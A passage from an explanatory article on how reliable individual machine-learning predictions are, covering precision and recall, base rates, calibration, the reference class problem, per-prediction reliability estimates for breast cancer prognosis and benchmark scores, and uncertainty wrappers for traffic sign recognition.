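# How reliable is one machine-learning prediction, and how much precision and recall does safety require?

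## Precision, recall and the reliability of one prediction

Precision and recall measure how well a machine-learning model sorts cases into "yes" and "no". The cases may be X-rays with and without a fracture, camera images with and without a pedestrian, or messages that do and do not ask for help with a crime. Engineers run the model on a test set, a collection of cases whose true answers are known, and count how often its outputs match those answers. The counts describe the model's average behaviour, but a doctor or a braking system has to act on one output at a time. Using the average to judge how reliable a single output is takes some statistics and a little philosophy.

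### Four outcomes and four ratios

A yes-or-no prediction can end in four ways. The model may flag a real positive (a true positive, TP, or hit) or fail to flag it (a false negative, FN, or miss). It may flag a real negative (a false positive, FP, or false alarm) or correctly leave it alone (a true negative, TN). The basic metrics are ratios of these counts:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that really are positive
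- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real positives that the model flags
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), which equals 1 − recall
- false alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of real negatives that the model flags

In medicine, recall is called sensitivity, precision is called positive predictive value, and one minus the false alarm rate is called specificity.

Suppose a model with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% meets 10,000 cases, 200 of them positive.

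| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real positives | 180 | 20 |
| 9,800 real negatives | 490 | 9,310 |

Of the 670 flagged cases, 180 are real, so the precision is 27%. The model catches 90% of the positives and wrongly flags only 5% of the negatives, but there are so many negatives that the false alarms outnumber the real cases it flags. If the same model were given 10,000 cases with 2,000 positives, it would correctly flag 1,800 and raise 400 false alarms, and its precision would be 82%.

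The thing that changed is the base rate, the share of real positives among the cases the model meets. Writing b for the base rate:

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false alarm rate × (1 − b))

A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate. This model's precision is 95% on a test set in which half the cases are positive, but below 2% when one case in a thousand is positive.

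The calculation assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same when the base rate changes. In *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) treat them as stable for practical purposes, but note that features of the population can change them. For example, a hospital that sees more cancer may also see more advanced cancer, which is easier to detect.

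Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide when positives are rare. The model in the table is right in 94.9% of cases, but a program that never flags anything would be right in 98%. In a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) also warn that answering "no" every time is 99% accurate for a phenomenon that occurs in 1% of cases.

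### Moving the decision threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flag a case when the score passes a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more cases, which raises both recall and the false alarm rate and usually lowers precision.

Monaghan and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a blood test for prostate cancer, using data on 2,162 men, of whom 499 had a clinically significant tumour. The score is PSA density, which is the level of a prostate protein in the blood divided by the volume of the prostate. They report recall and specificity at three cut-offs. The missed cancers and the precision at the highest and lowest cut-offs can be calculated from these figures.

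| Cut-off | Recall | False alarm rate | Missed cancers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 97% | 2 | 24% |
| 0.08 | 98% | 84% | 10 | 26% |
| 0.15 | 72% | 43% | 140 | 33% |

The base rate of cancer among these men was 23%, and a positive result at the middle cut-off raised a man's probability of cancer to only about 26%. A negative result was more informative, because 96% of the men below that cut-off were free of significant cancer.

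There is no formula for choosing the right row, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that precision matters most where a false "yes" is the dangerous error, as when a face recognition system opens a locked door, and that recall matters most where a miss is more dangerous, as when software reads a scan for cancer. They also point out that a safety claim concerns a classifier at one threshold. Summary scores that average over all thresholds are less useful here than for comparing models, and a requirement would more likely set minimum values for precision and recall together.

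Misses and false alarms can both be dangerous. In *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems*, Gharib and Bondavalli give the example of a vehicle that must detect pedestrians. A miss can kill the pedestrian, while a false alarm can make the car brake unnecessarily and cause a different accident. Moving a single threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so they propose two thresholds, with "I do not know" as the answer between them. They describe the answers outside this middle band as guaranteed correct, which is too strong because the thresholds are set to keep errors within a tolerable rate, and some errors will remain. The car also still needs a safe way to behave when its detector gives no answer.

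### Easy cases, hard cases and their average

Two models with 95% accuracy can differ greatly in how reliable they are on a particular case. One might be right 95% of the time on every sort of case, while another is right 99% of the time on the easy nine tenths and 59% of the time on the rest, since 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. On the hard tenth, the second model's predictions are not much more reliable than a coin toss, even though its overall accuracy is 95%.

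*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The model's recall was 98.1% overall but 90.0% on subtle fractures, presumably the ones doctors most want help with.

In a worse example from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a model looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. In the test set, 80% of the positive cases already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. Precision was 0.90 on cases with a drain and 0.60 on cases without. Some of that gap could be a base-rate effect, since drained cases were more common. But the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one and does not depend on the base rate, also fell, from 0.94 with a drain to 0.77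 without. The model had apparently learned to detect the drain, so it performed worse on untreated patients, whose lives were still at risk.

The weak group is usually unlabelled, which makes it harder to find. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to cluster the test images instead of relying on labelled groups. A model that looks for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays was around 90% accurate on most clusters but less than 60% accurate on some. Grouping the same patients by recorded attributes such as sex and age did not reveal the weak groups.

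One skin lesion data set contained a cluster of 738 images on which the model's accuracy was 5%. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so almost all of the errors must have been false alarms. Because the clustering method also uses the model's own scores, the cluster may consist largely of lesions that the model flagged, and among flagged cases accuracy and precision are the same. If so, the 5% mostly reflects the low precision of any detector for a rare disease, and only partly a problem specific to an unusual kind of mole.

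### What "reliable" can mean for one output

Someone who asks how reliable a prediction is may want the probability that it is right, such as a 90% chance that a lesion is benign. If the prediction is a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian, the likely size of the error is more useful, as in "20 metres, give or take one". Or they may want a set of answers that contains the truth with a stated probability, such as "50 or 80" for a blurred speed limit sign. Engineers use such prediction sets for robots that work beside people.

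When there are only two possible answers, a 90% probability for "benign" is enough, because the other answer has the remaining 10%. With forty kinds of traffic sign, the probability of the first guess doesn't indicate what the sign might be if that guess is wrong. A set of possible answers does, though it can be too large to act on.

Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, raise a more basic difficulty, using the example of a judge at a bail hearing who has a computed risk score for one defendant. Probabilities, intervals and prediction sets come with guarantees that hold on average over a whole population, and these guarantees can fail for people whom the data represent poorly. They propose a distrust score for each new case, which rises when few recorded cases resemble it or when the similar cases had conflicting outcomes. A high score is a warning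 that the prediction may be wrong, but it does not give the probability of an error. In their experiments, models erred more often where distrust was high.

### Why one outcome settles nothing

A single outcome can prove a probability forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0 or 1. If a model gives a tumour a 90% chance of being malignant and it turns out to be benign, the model may have been wrong, or the 90% may have been correct and this tumour was among the one in ten expected to be benign.

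So what is the difference between a prediction of 0.6 and one of 0.9, if the event either happens or doesn't? Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, answers that it shows up in bulk. Of 100 events with a prediction of 0.6, about 60 should happen, and of 100 with a prediction of 0.9, about 90. Predictions that match frequencies in this way are *calibrated*. In Höltgen's general definition, the sum of the predictions over a set of cases equals the number of events that occur in it. The more familiar definition applies the test separately at each score, as Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, writes it:

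P(Y = 1 | s = r) = r

Here s is the score, and Y = 1 means the event occurs. The event must occur in a share r of the cases with score r.

Ten independent events can be enough to distinguish a forecast of 0.9 from one of 0.6. If nine or ten of them happen, the result is consistent with 0.9 but casts doubt on 0.6, because a result that high would occur less than 5% of the time if each event had a 0.6 probability.

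Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a forecaster who works where it rains on half of all days and announces a 50% chance of rain every evening. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A colleague with a crystal ball, who always announces 0% or 100% and is always right, passes the same test. The result also depends on which days are checked. If it rains on every odd-numbered day and stays dry on the others, the first forecaster fails a check of the odd-numbered days alone, because he announced 50% and it rained every time.

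Höltgen adds that calibrated predictions give the number of events to expect but not which cases they will be. That is enough for a gambler with equal stakes on every bet. When some errors do far more harm than others, as with the untreated collapsed lungs, the predictions must also be calibrated among the high-stakes cases.

### The reference class problem

Testing a probability requires a group of similar cases, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. Dawid's example is the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. An insurer can look up the death rate among men of Sam's age, men of his age who smoke, or men of his age who smoke and exercise. Sam belongs to all of these groups, but each has a different death rate. Adding details makes the group more like Sam but also smaller, until it contains only Sam and provides only one outcome. Philosophers call this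 the reference class problem.

*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) notes that valid medical risk models can give the same patient very different risks because they use different risk factors. Each model may be right about the groups of patients that its risk factors define.

Hu shows that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated in every group at once. If a model makes mistakes, its scores will be off within the group of people it was mistaken about. That group is somewhat artificial, since nobody could have defined it in advance, but a milder version of her point is harder to dismiss. Under any imperfect model, a real person belongs to some groups in which the scores are calibrated and to others in which they are not, and calibration within one group does not show that it is the right group for judging that person's score.

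In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) are more hopeful. They agree that nobody can measure the probability of a one-off event. Rainfall records would look the same whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or half the days, picked at random in advance, were certain to be wet. But two models that disagree substantially about many people can be used to correct each other. Among the cases where they disagree, there is a large group for which their average predictions clearly differ. The measured average outcome in that group shows that at least one model is wrong. The procedure is to correct that model on the group and compare the two again. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process must stop soon, with two models that agree on nearly everybody.

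Models that agree can still be wrong, and there may be a remaining 1% of people on whom they differ. For these people, Roth and colleagues suggest a panel of experts or the benefit of the doubt. This seems sensible, because when two equally good models give one person very different risks, the disagreement alone is a reason not to rely on either number.

Before looking at the outcomes, the analyst needs to choose a group of cases that resemble the one at hand in the ways that seem to matter. The group must also be large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate.

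### How much a test result proves

A model that misses 20 of 200 positives in a test has an observed miss rate of 10%. Its true miss rate, meaning the rate over an unlimited number of such cases, could be higher, because the model may have missed unusually few positives in this sample by chance. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) limit gives an upper bound on the true rate at a chosen confidence level.

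Suppose a test of n independent cases produces k errors. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the error rate p at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of just 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. If the true rate were above this p, a result at least as good as the observed one would occur less than one time in twenty. For 20 misses in 200 the limit is about 14%, so the test supports a recall of at least 86%, somewhat below the reported 90%. For the same observed miss rate, the limit is much higher in a small group. The hip fracture study had 38 subtle fractures, and a recall of 90% means that the model missed about four of them. The upper limit on that miss rate is about 22%.

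With no errors, the formula becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and for large n the solution is very nearly p = 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million, or nearly five million if one trial fails.

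The 95% describes the method over many such tests. The limit will be above the true rate at least 95% of the time, but no one can tell from a particular test's results whether that test is one of the exceptions.

The trials must also be independent. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contain 300 images of the same pedestrian, but if the detector finds her in the first frame it will probably find her in the rest, so the video is much closer to one trial than to 300. The test cases must come from the same mix as the cases in use, and the limit applies to the average over that mix. If a tenth of the 300 trials without a failure were hard cases, the test bounds the failure rate on hard cases at only about 10%.

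Anyone who has to rely on such a system still faces two practical questions. The first is how far they can trust a single output. Researchers have answered this rather differently for breast cancer patients, traffic signs, language models and robots that work beside people. The second is how high precision and recall must be before a system whose errors hurt people is safe enough to use. People have had to set numbers for aircraft, emergency braking, medical screening and the filters that guard AI models against misuse, and they have not all used the same method.

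## Breast cancer recurrence: judging a prediction by similar cases

Breast cancer can return almost 20 years after surgery. Computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana in Slovenia tried to predict when it would, using the records of 1,035 patients who had surgery at the city's Clinical Center between 1983 and 1987. Bosnić and Kononenko (2010), in *Automatic selection of reliability estimates for individual regression predictions*, describe this as a mix of two problems, since a model has to predict whether the cancer will return and, if so, when. They chose locally weighted regression, which fits a small model around each new patient and gives similar patients more weight, because its average error was low compared with the alternatives.

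Doctors deciding on a treatment, however, need to know how far to trust the forecast for one patient. In *Reliable Classifications with Machine Learning*, Kukar and Kononenko (2002) suspected that machine-learning systems mostly went unused, despite usually classifying cases more accurately than experts, because the reliability of a single prediction was hard to estimate.

Some models come with error estimates derived from their own mathematics. The Ljubljana group wanted estimates that would work with any model, so they treated the model as a black box, which they could retrain and query without looking inside it. But most of the resulting numbers have no fixed scale. A larger value means a less reliable prediction, but a value of 3 doesn't mean an error of three years.

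### Six ways to score one prediction

The group developed six methods, and Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013), in *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, give the formulas.

Local sensitivity analysis measures how much a prediction changes when one invented record is added to the training data. Suppose the model predicts that a patient's cancer will return after 15 years. The analyst adds her to the training data with a slightly different answer, say 17 years, retrains the model and runs it on her case again. The analyst then repeats the test with 13 years. One invented record should make little difference if the data contain many patients like her, so a large change means the prediction was based on few similar patients.

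Write K for the original prediction, K₊ for the prediction after an upward shift and K₋ for the prediction after a downward shift. Averaged over several sizes of shift, the two estimates are:

- SAvar = average of (K₊ − K₋)
- SAbias = average of [(K₊ − K) + (K₋ − K)] / 2

If the new predictions are 15.8 and 14.6 years, this pair of shifts gives an SAvar of 1.2 and an SAbias of 0.2. The positive SAbias means that the prediction moved further up than down, which suggests that 15 years may be too low.

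This method does not suit every model. In ordinary linear regression, the two movements are always equal and opposite, so SAbias is zero for any data. SAvar then depends on where the patient lies relative to the other patients, but not on how well the model fits them.

Inverse transduction applies the same idea to classifiers, which predict a category instead of a number. The analyst labels the new case with the model's first choice, second choice or least likely category, adds it to the training data and retrains the model. The reliability estimate is the distance between the old and new probabilities for that case. Kukar and Kononenko tested their transductive method with six learning algorithms on 14 data sets. They report that it often improved reliability estimation by more than 100% over existing approaches. That figure describes how well the method identified unreliable answers, and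 the classifiers did not become more accurate.

To calculate bagging variance (BAGV), the analyst trains 50 copies of the model, each on a random resample of the training data, and takes the variance of their predictions for the patient. This requires no invented labels. If half the copies predict 14 years and half predict 16, the variance is 1. If half predict 10 and half predict 20, it is 25. A low variance shows that the prediction doesn't depend much on which patients were in the training data, though all 50 copies can make the same mistake.

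Local cross-validation (LCV) directly measures errors on similar patients. The analyst finds the new patient's nearest neighbours, the training cases with the most similar features. In the group's experiments, these were a tenth of the training set. The analyst then leaves out one neighbour at a time, trains a local model on the others and compares its prediction for the missing neighbour with the known answer. The average error is the reliability estimate for the new patient's prediction.

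CNK is simpler still. It is the average answer among the nearest neighbours, usually five, minus the model's prediction:

CNK = (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅) / 5 − K

If the cancer returned after 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 years in the five most similar patients, the average is 12 years. The model predicts 15, so CNK = 12 − 15 = −3. The minus sign suggests that 15 years is too long. This signed value is called CNK-s, and the value without the sign, here 3, is called CNK-a.

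Five neighbours with recurrences after 2, 3, 12, 20 and 23 years also average 12 and give −3, but such scattered outcomes are a much weaker reason to doubt the prediction of 15 years. Combining CNK-a with a measure of variation may help, and the group's best all-round estimate, BVCK, is the average of CNK-a and BAGV. CNK is unsuitable for a model that predicts by averaging the nearest neighbours, because both make nearly the same calculation.

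CNK has a direction and the same units as the prediction, so it can also be used as a correction. Kononenko and colleagues describe adjusting an electricity load forecast with CNK, which gave better accuracy than the Kalman filter, a standard correction method.

The last method, DENS, uses only the density of the training cases around the new case, not their answers. It is based on the assumption that errors are larger where there are few training cases.

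### How well the scores tracked real errors

Bosnić and Kononenko tested nine versions of these estimates for models that predict numbers, using 28 data sets and eight types of model. They left out one case at a time, trained the model on the rest, and recorded the estimates and the actual error for the omitted case. They calculated the correlation between each estimate and the errors across the data set, and counted the estimate as successful if the correlation was positive and statistically significant at the 5% level.

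| Model | Most successful estimate | Data sets on which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Regression trees | CNK-s | 86% |
| Bagged regression trees | BVCK | 61% |
| Random forests | LCV | 61% |
| Support vector machines | LCV | 61% |
| Linear regression | CNK-a | 57% |
| Generalized additive model | CNK-a | 57% |
| Neural networks | BVCK | 54% |
| Locally weighted regression | BAGV and LCV | 46% |

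The figure for regression trees may be high because a tree sorts cases into groups and gives everyone in a group the same prediction. The five nearest neighbours therefore often contain detail that the tree has discarded. A more flexible model has already used most of that detail, which leaves less for CNK to detect.

BVCK had the best average, succeeding in 54% of the 224 combinations of model and data set. DENS did not do especially well with any model. The data set mattered more than the model. On the "cpu" data set, 81% of the combinations of estimate and model succeeded, but only 6% did on one with 286 breast tumour cases and 1% on one with 20 brain sizes. On the hardest data sets, the estimates were no better than random numbers, which would succeed about 2.5% of the time.

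The standard for success is also low. With 200 cases, a correlation of 0.14 is enough for statistical significance, but an estimate with that correlation accounts for only 2% of the variation in the errors. It might help somewhat in sorting a large set of predictions into more and less doubtful ones, but it would hardly help with a single patient.

Since no estimate works everywhere, Bosnić and Kononenko propose choosing one for each data set and model by internal cross-validation. They divide the training data into parts, calculate how well each estimate correlates with the errors in each part, and keep the estimate with the highest average correlation. The chosen estimates succeeded in 73% of tests and never had a significant correlation in the wrong direction. The method is slow, needing at least 6,600 rounds of training for 100 cases, so they ran it on only 15 of the 28 data sets, though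 they picked these to include easy and hard ones. The 73% is therefore not fully comparable with BVCK's 54%. A quicker method, which predicts the best estimate from features of the data set and model, succeeded in 57% of tests.

The breast cancer results were much weaker. Of the nine estimates, only BVCK had a significant positive correlation with the error, and at 0.071 it accounted for about half of one percent of the variation. Both selection methods picked BVCK, which Bosnić and Kononenko take as a sign of the approach's potential. But nine useless estimates, tested independently, would have about a one in five chance of producing at least one significant positive correlation. These estimates overlap, so the exact chance is different, but one weak success among nine is poor evidence. DENS had a significant correlation of −0.074, so predictions for unusual patients had, if anything, slightly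 smaller errors than the rest.

Doctors may be no better at judging which predictions to trust. *Estimation of Individual Prediction Reliability Using Sensitivity Analysis of Regression Models* (Bosnić, 2008) compared its reliability estimates with medical experts' own judgements of individual predictions in a prognosis problem. The estimates and the judgements did not differ significantly in how they correlated with the prediction error. This is encouraging only if the experts could tell good predictions from bad ones, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two were equally good.

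### From a score to a range of years

A doctor would probably find "between 9 and 17 years" more useful than a score of 3. Kononenko and colleagues also built such prediction intervals from similar cases. One version uses the model's errors on the nearest 5% of the training cases, which would be about 50 of the breast cancer patients. The average error shifts the prediction up or down, and the spread of the errors sets the width of the interval. Another version divides the training cases into clusters and uses the middle 95% of the errors in the nearest cluster.

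In a comparison on 36 data sets, the neighbourhood methods mostly gave the narrowest intervals. The extremely narrow ones usually had zero coverage, meaning that they never contained the true answer. This is probably because these methods measure errors on the same cases that trained the model. A model flexible enough to reproduce its training answers makes almost no errors on them, so its intervals become extremely narrow. Some methods based on bagging had the opposite problem, with intervals so wide that they contained every test answer. Quantile regression forests gave the best compromise. They use a collection of decision trees to determine which training cases count as similar and how much weight each one gets.

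### Auditing a model after training

Retraining a model 50 times takes little compute for a table of 1,035 patients but a lot for a large neural network. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, propose resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), which approximates, without retraining, how much a prediction would change if the model had learned from a different sample of the same population.

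A resample of n cases, drawn with replacement, will include some training cases twice or more and omit others. Let w be the list of how often each case appears, and w₀ the original list, in which every case appears once. RUE estimates the parameters that retraining would have produced:

θ* ≈ θ − H⁻¹ L (w − w₀)

Here θ is the trained parameters. L describes how the loss (a measure of the model's error) on each training case changes with the parameters. H describes the curvature of the total loss, which is high in directions where the data determine the parameters well. The matrix H⁻¹L needs calculating only once. Each imaginary retraining then takes one multiplication, and the standard deviation of the resulting predictions is the reliability score.

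Schulam and Saria show that for many common models and a large training set, the square of this score is approximately a sum over the training cases:

σ²(x) ≈ Σ rᵢ² × k(x, xᵢ)

The term rᵢ is the model's error on training case i, and k(x, xᵢ) measures how similarly the model treats that case and the new one. This formula combines two older principles. Under the density principle, a prediction is more reliable if the training data contain similar cases. Under the local fit principle, it is more reliable if the model made small errors on those cases.

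The simplest model, which predicts the average recurrence time for everyone, shows how the formula works. In this model all patients are equally similar, so k equals 1/n² for each, and the sum is the variance of the recurrence times divided by n. With 100 patients whose times have a standard deviation of 5 years, the score is 5/√100, or half a year. The score would be lower with more patients and higher with more scattered outcomes.

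But a typical patient's recurrence will still be about five years away from that average. The half year is the uncertainty in the average. With enough data it would shrink towards zero, but patients' recurrence times would vary as much as before. A low score therefore shows that a new sample of similar patients would barely change the prediction, though the prediction could still be far from this patient's outcome.

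In experiments, Schulam and Saria found that RUE detected inaccurate predictions better than existing tools for auditing trained models. They also turned its scores into full probability distributions, which were competitive with those from methods that build uncertainty estimates into training. But RUE requires the training data and access to the model's internals, and inverting H can take a great deal of computation for a large network.

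Shahbazi and Asudeh's more basic objection to resampling is that no resample can contain a kind of person missing from the original data. If the models trained on the resamples all extrapolate in the same way, they will agree and the prediction will look reliable. Shahbazi and Asudeh therefore compute their distrust measures from the data set alone, so the measures are the same for any model trained on it. For each new case, they find the distance to its k-th nearest record and how much the outcomes within that distance disagree. Functions learned from the data convert the distance into a probability that the case is poorly represented, and the disagreement into a probability that its outcome is uncertain. In the bail example, a judge who rejects a risk score could cite a high probability of poor representation, meaning that the data contain too few similar defendants.

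Because the distrust value doesn't depend on the model, two models trained on the same records receive the same value for a defendant, even if one has made large errors on similar people and the other has not. The value reflects the density of similar records and the disagreement among their outcomes, but not how well the model fits them, so it makes sense to use it alongside a model-based estimate, as Shahbazi and Asudeh recommend.

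In June 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined several of these ideas in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* to predict how language models would score on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare them. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores. When they hid known scores from it, half of its predictions were within 4.6 points of the published score.

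To show which predictions to trust, the researchers give each one a probability that it is reliable and a 90% interval whose width is based on prediction errors on known scores. The probability and interval depend on how many scores are available for the model and the benchmark, whether similar models and benchmarks exist, how recent the comparison models are, and how much several prediction methods disagree. The disagreement between methods resembles bagging variance, while the other factors describe what similar cases are available. Similarity here means that scores rise and fall together, so the researchers could test its importance by removing every benchmark with a correlation of at least 0.85 with the target and predicting again.

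The 90% rate may not hold for every kind of missing score. Developers publish more results for popular models on popular benchmarks, so the known scores that set the width of the intervals are not a random sample of the table. The true rate could be lower for an obscure model on a rarely used benchmark.

### When similar cases mislead

Most of these methods assume that a model makes similar errors on similar cases. This is reasonable when the cases are similar in the ways that affect the outcome, but a small distance between their recorded features does not guarantee that.

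The problem gets worse as the number of features grows. If 1,035 patients were spread evenly over two features, a square containing five of them would cover about 7% of each feature's range. With ten features, a box containing five patients would have to cover 59% of each range, and with thirty features, 84%. The nearest patients could then differ greatly in age, tumour size and almost every other feature. Real patients are not spread evenly, so their nearest neighbours are more similar than this, but irrelevant features still add to the distance and can push comparable patients out of the nearest five.

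Schulam and Saria measure similarity as the model does, since a neural network may treat two images as nearly identical even when their pixels differ a lot. This helps if the model has learned the right features. The collapsed-lung model in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study had apparently learned to rely on chest drains, so it probably represented an untreated patient much like a healthy one. By the model's measure, most of that patient's neighbours would then be healthy people it had classified correctly, so a dangerous miss could receive a good reliability score.

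Small neighbourhoods also give noisy estimates. If recurrence times among similar patients have a standard deviation of 5 years, the average of five such patients has a standard error of 5/√5, or about 2.2 years. The CNK of −3 in the earlier example could then easily be due to chance. Using 100 neighbours would reduce the standard error to half a year, but the hundredth-nearest patient may have little in common with the nearest. This is the reference class problem again. The internal cross-validation proposed by Bosnić and Kononenko only helps to choose the estimate that has worked best on average for the data set.

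A search for the five nearest neighbours returns five cases even when none is similar to the new one. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, therefore also consider searching within a fixed radius, which may find no cases. They look for neighbours both among the raw inputs and among the network's internal representations. If every neighbour has the label that the network predicted, the output is "I know". If only some do, it is "I may know". If there are no neighbours, or none has the predicted label, it is "I don't know".

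The radius has to suit the data. A tiny radius makes every answer "I don't know", and a huge one makes every answer "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose the radius that gives the most "I know" answers on a separate set of cases. They concede that a single radius may be too strict in one region of the data and too loose in another, so they also propose combining the radius with a fixed number of neighbours.

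None of this helps much if the relation between features and outcomes has changed. The Ljubljana patients had surgery in the 1980s. A patient today could match five of them on every recorded feature and still have a different outlook because treatment has improved. The density would be high, the neighbours might agree, and the old model might have fitted them well. Shahbazi and Asudeh's measures can flag a patient unlike any in the records, but they would miss this change because the patient would still look well represented.

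Zeng and Papailiopoulos account for change more directly. They include the age of the comparison models in their reliability estimate, and they tested BenchPress on 27 language models using only earlier releases for comparison. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. A few scores for the new model helped more than adding older models to the comparison.

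New benchmark scores take hours or days to obtain, but breast cancer outcomes can take decades. *Package 'predReliability'* (Cof, 2020) provides software that calculates several of the Ljubljana estimates and tests how well each one tracks the errors on a user's own data. A hospital could run that test before showing the estimates to doctors, but only on patients whose outcomes it already knows. To test predictions of recurrence 20 years after surgery, it would have to use patients who received the treatments of 20 years ago.

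## Traffic signs: an upper limit on the error of each output

Anyone can check a model's reading of a traffic sign by looking at the picture, whereas a doctor may have to wait 20 years to find out whether a cancer prognosis was right. Developers can therefore count thousands of a model's errors, in sunshine and in rain, and use the counts to estimate an upper limit on how often it will misread signs in similar conditions. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, do this with an "uncertainty wrapper", a separate program that attaches such a limit to each output of an existing model.

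Most sign recognition models attach a percentage to each answer, but this percentage is often a poor estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

### The network's own score

A neural network that classifies signs calculates a number, called a logit, for each kind of sign. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive scores that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the only possible signs are speed limits of 50, 80 and 60, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the score for 50 is 87%. The formula doesn't ensure that 87% of such answers are right. Training raises the score of the correct sign on the training images, and a large network can push these scores close to 100% without becoming equally accurate on new images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), by Guo and colleagues, reported that the calibration of modern networks got worse even as their error rates fell.

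The usual measure of the problem is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the outputs into bins by their top score and compares the average score in each bin with the accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, and n is the total. If 600 of 1,000 outputs have an average score of 95% and an accuracy of 92%, and the other 400 have an average score of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, the ECE is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8 percentage points.

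Guo and colleagues found that the simplest repair, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With T = 2, the score for the 50 sign drops from 87% to 67%. The order of the signs stays the same, so the accuracy does too. Developers choose the T that makes the correct labels in a calibration set most likely. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports results for four conventionally trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Temperature scaling reduced their ECE from 3.5–4.6% to 1.1–1.8%.

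But a low ECE can hide large errors in particular conditions. Suppose four fifths of the outputs with a score of 90% come from dry weather, and 95% of those are right, but only 70% of the outputs from rain are right. Overall, 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% are right, so the outputs with this score count as perfectly calibrated. In a wet month with equal numbers of dry and rainy images at this score, their accuracy would fall to 82.5%.

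### Calibration when the images change

A temperature chosen on clear images does not account for rain or fog. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared many methods on shifted data, meaning inputs that differ from the training data. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), they found that adjusting scores after training was not enough, while ensembles stayed better calibrated.

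Newer models have the same difficulty. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such adjustments worked well on ordinary and mildly corrupted images, but could make calibration worse when the shift was severe. Newer models still had a lower ECE than older ones after the adjustment. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on satellite images with artificial clouds added. For one model under fairly heavy cloud, the ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after, so the scores and the accuracy still differed by about 40 percentage points on average.

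A deep ensemble averages the scores of several networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. If the networks disagree about a sign, the average score is lower. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) gives five as a typical number of networks. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of networks.

The evidence for ensembles is mixed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, they helped somewhat under cloud but left large calibration errors. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites conflicting findings on whether an ensemble is better calibrated than its individual members. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) presents evidence that the disagreement among members, which is supposed to indicate uncertainty, can collapse as networks get larger.

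### A tree of driving conditions

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced a wrapper that estimates a network's reliability without changing the network. Like the Ljubljana estimates for cancer prognoses, it treats the network as a black box, but its output has a fixed meaning as an upper limit on the probability that the reading is wrong, at a stated confidence level.

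To build a wrapper, developers record the conditions for each training image, such as rain, darkness or how large the sign appears, and whether the network read the sign correctly. A learning algorithm then produces a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that separates images the network often misreads from those it rarely misreads. One question might be whether more than 2 mm of rain is falling per hour. Each path through the questions ends in a group of images called a leaf. On the road, the answers can come from a rain sensor or from a second network that detects rain in the image.

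The developers then sort a separate set of calibration images into the leaves and count the errors in each. They need new images because the algorithm chose its questions to fit the training errors, including some that occurred by chance. The calibration images must also represent the conditions in which the car will drive.

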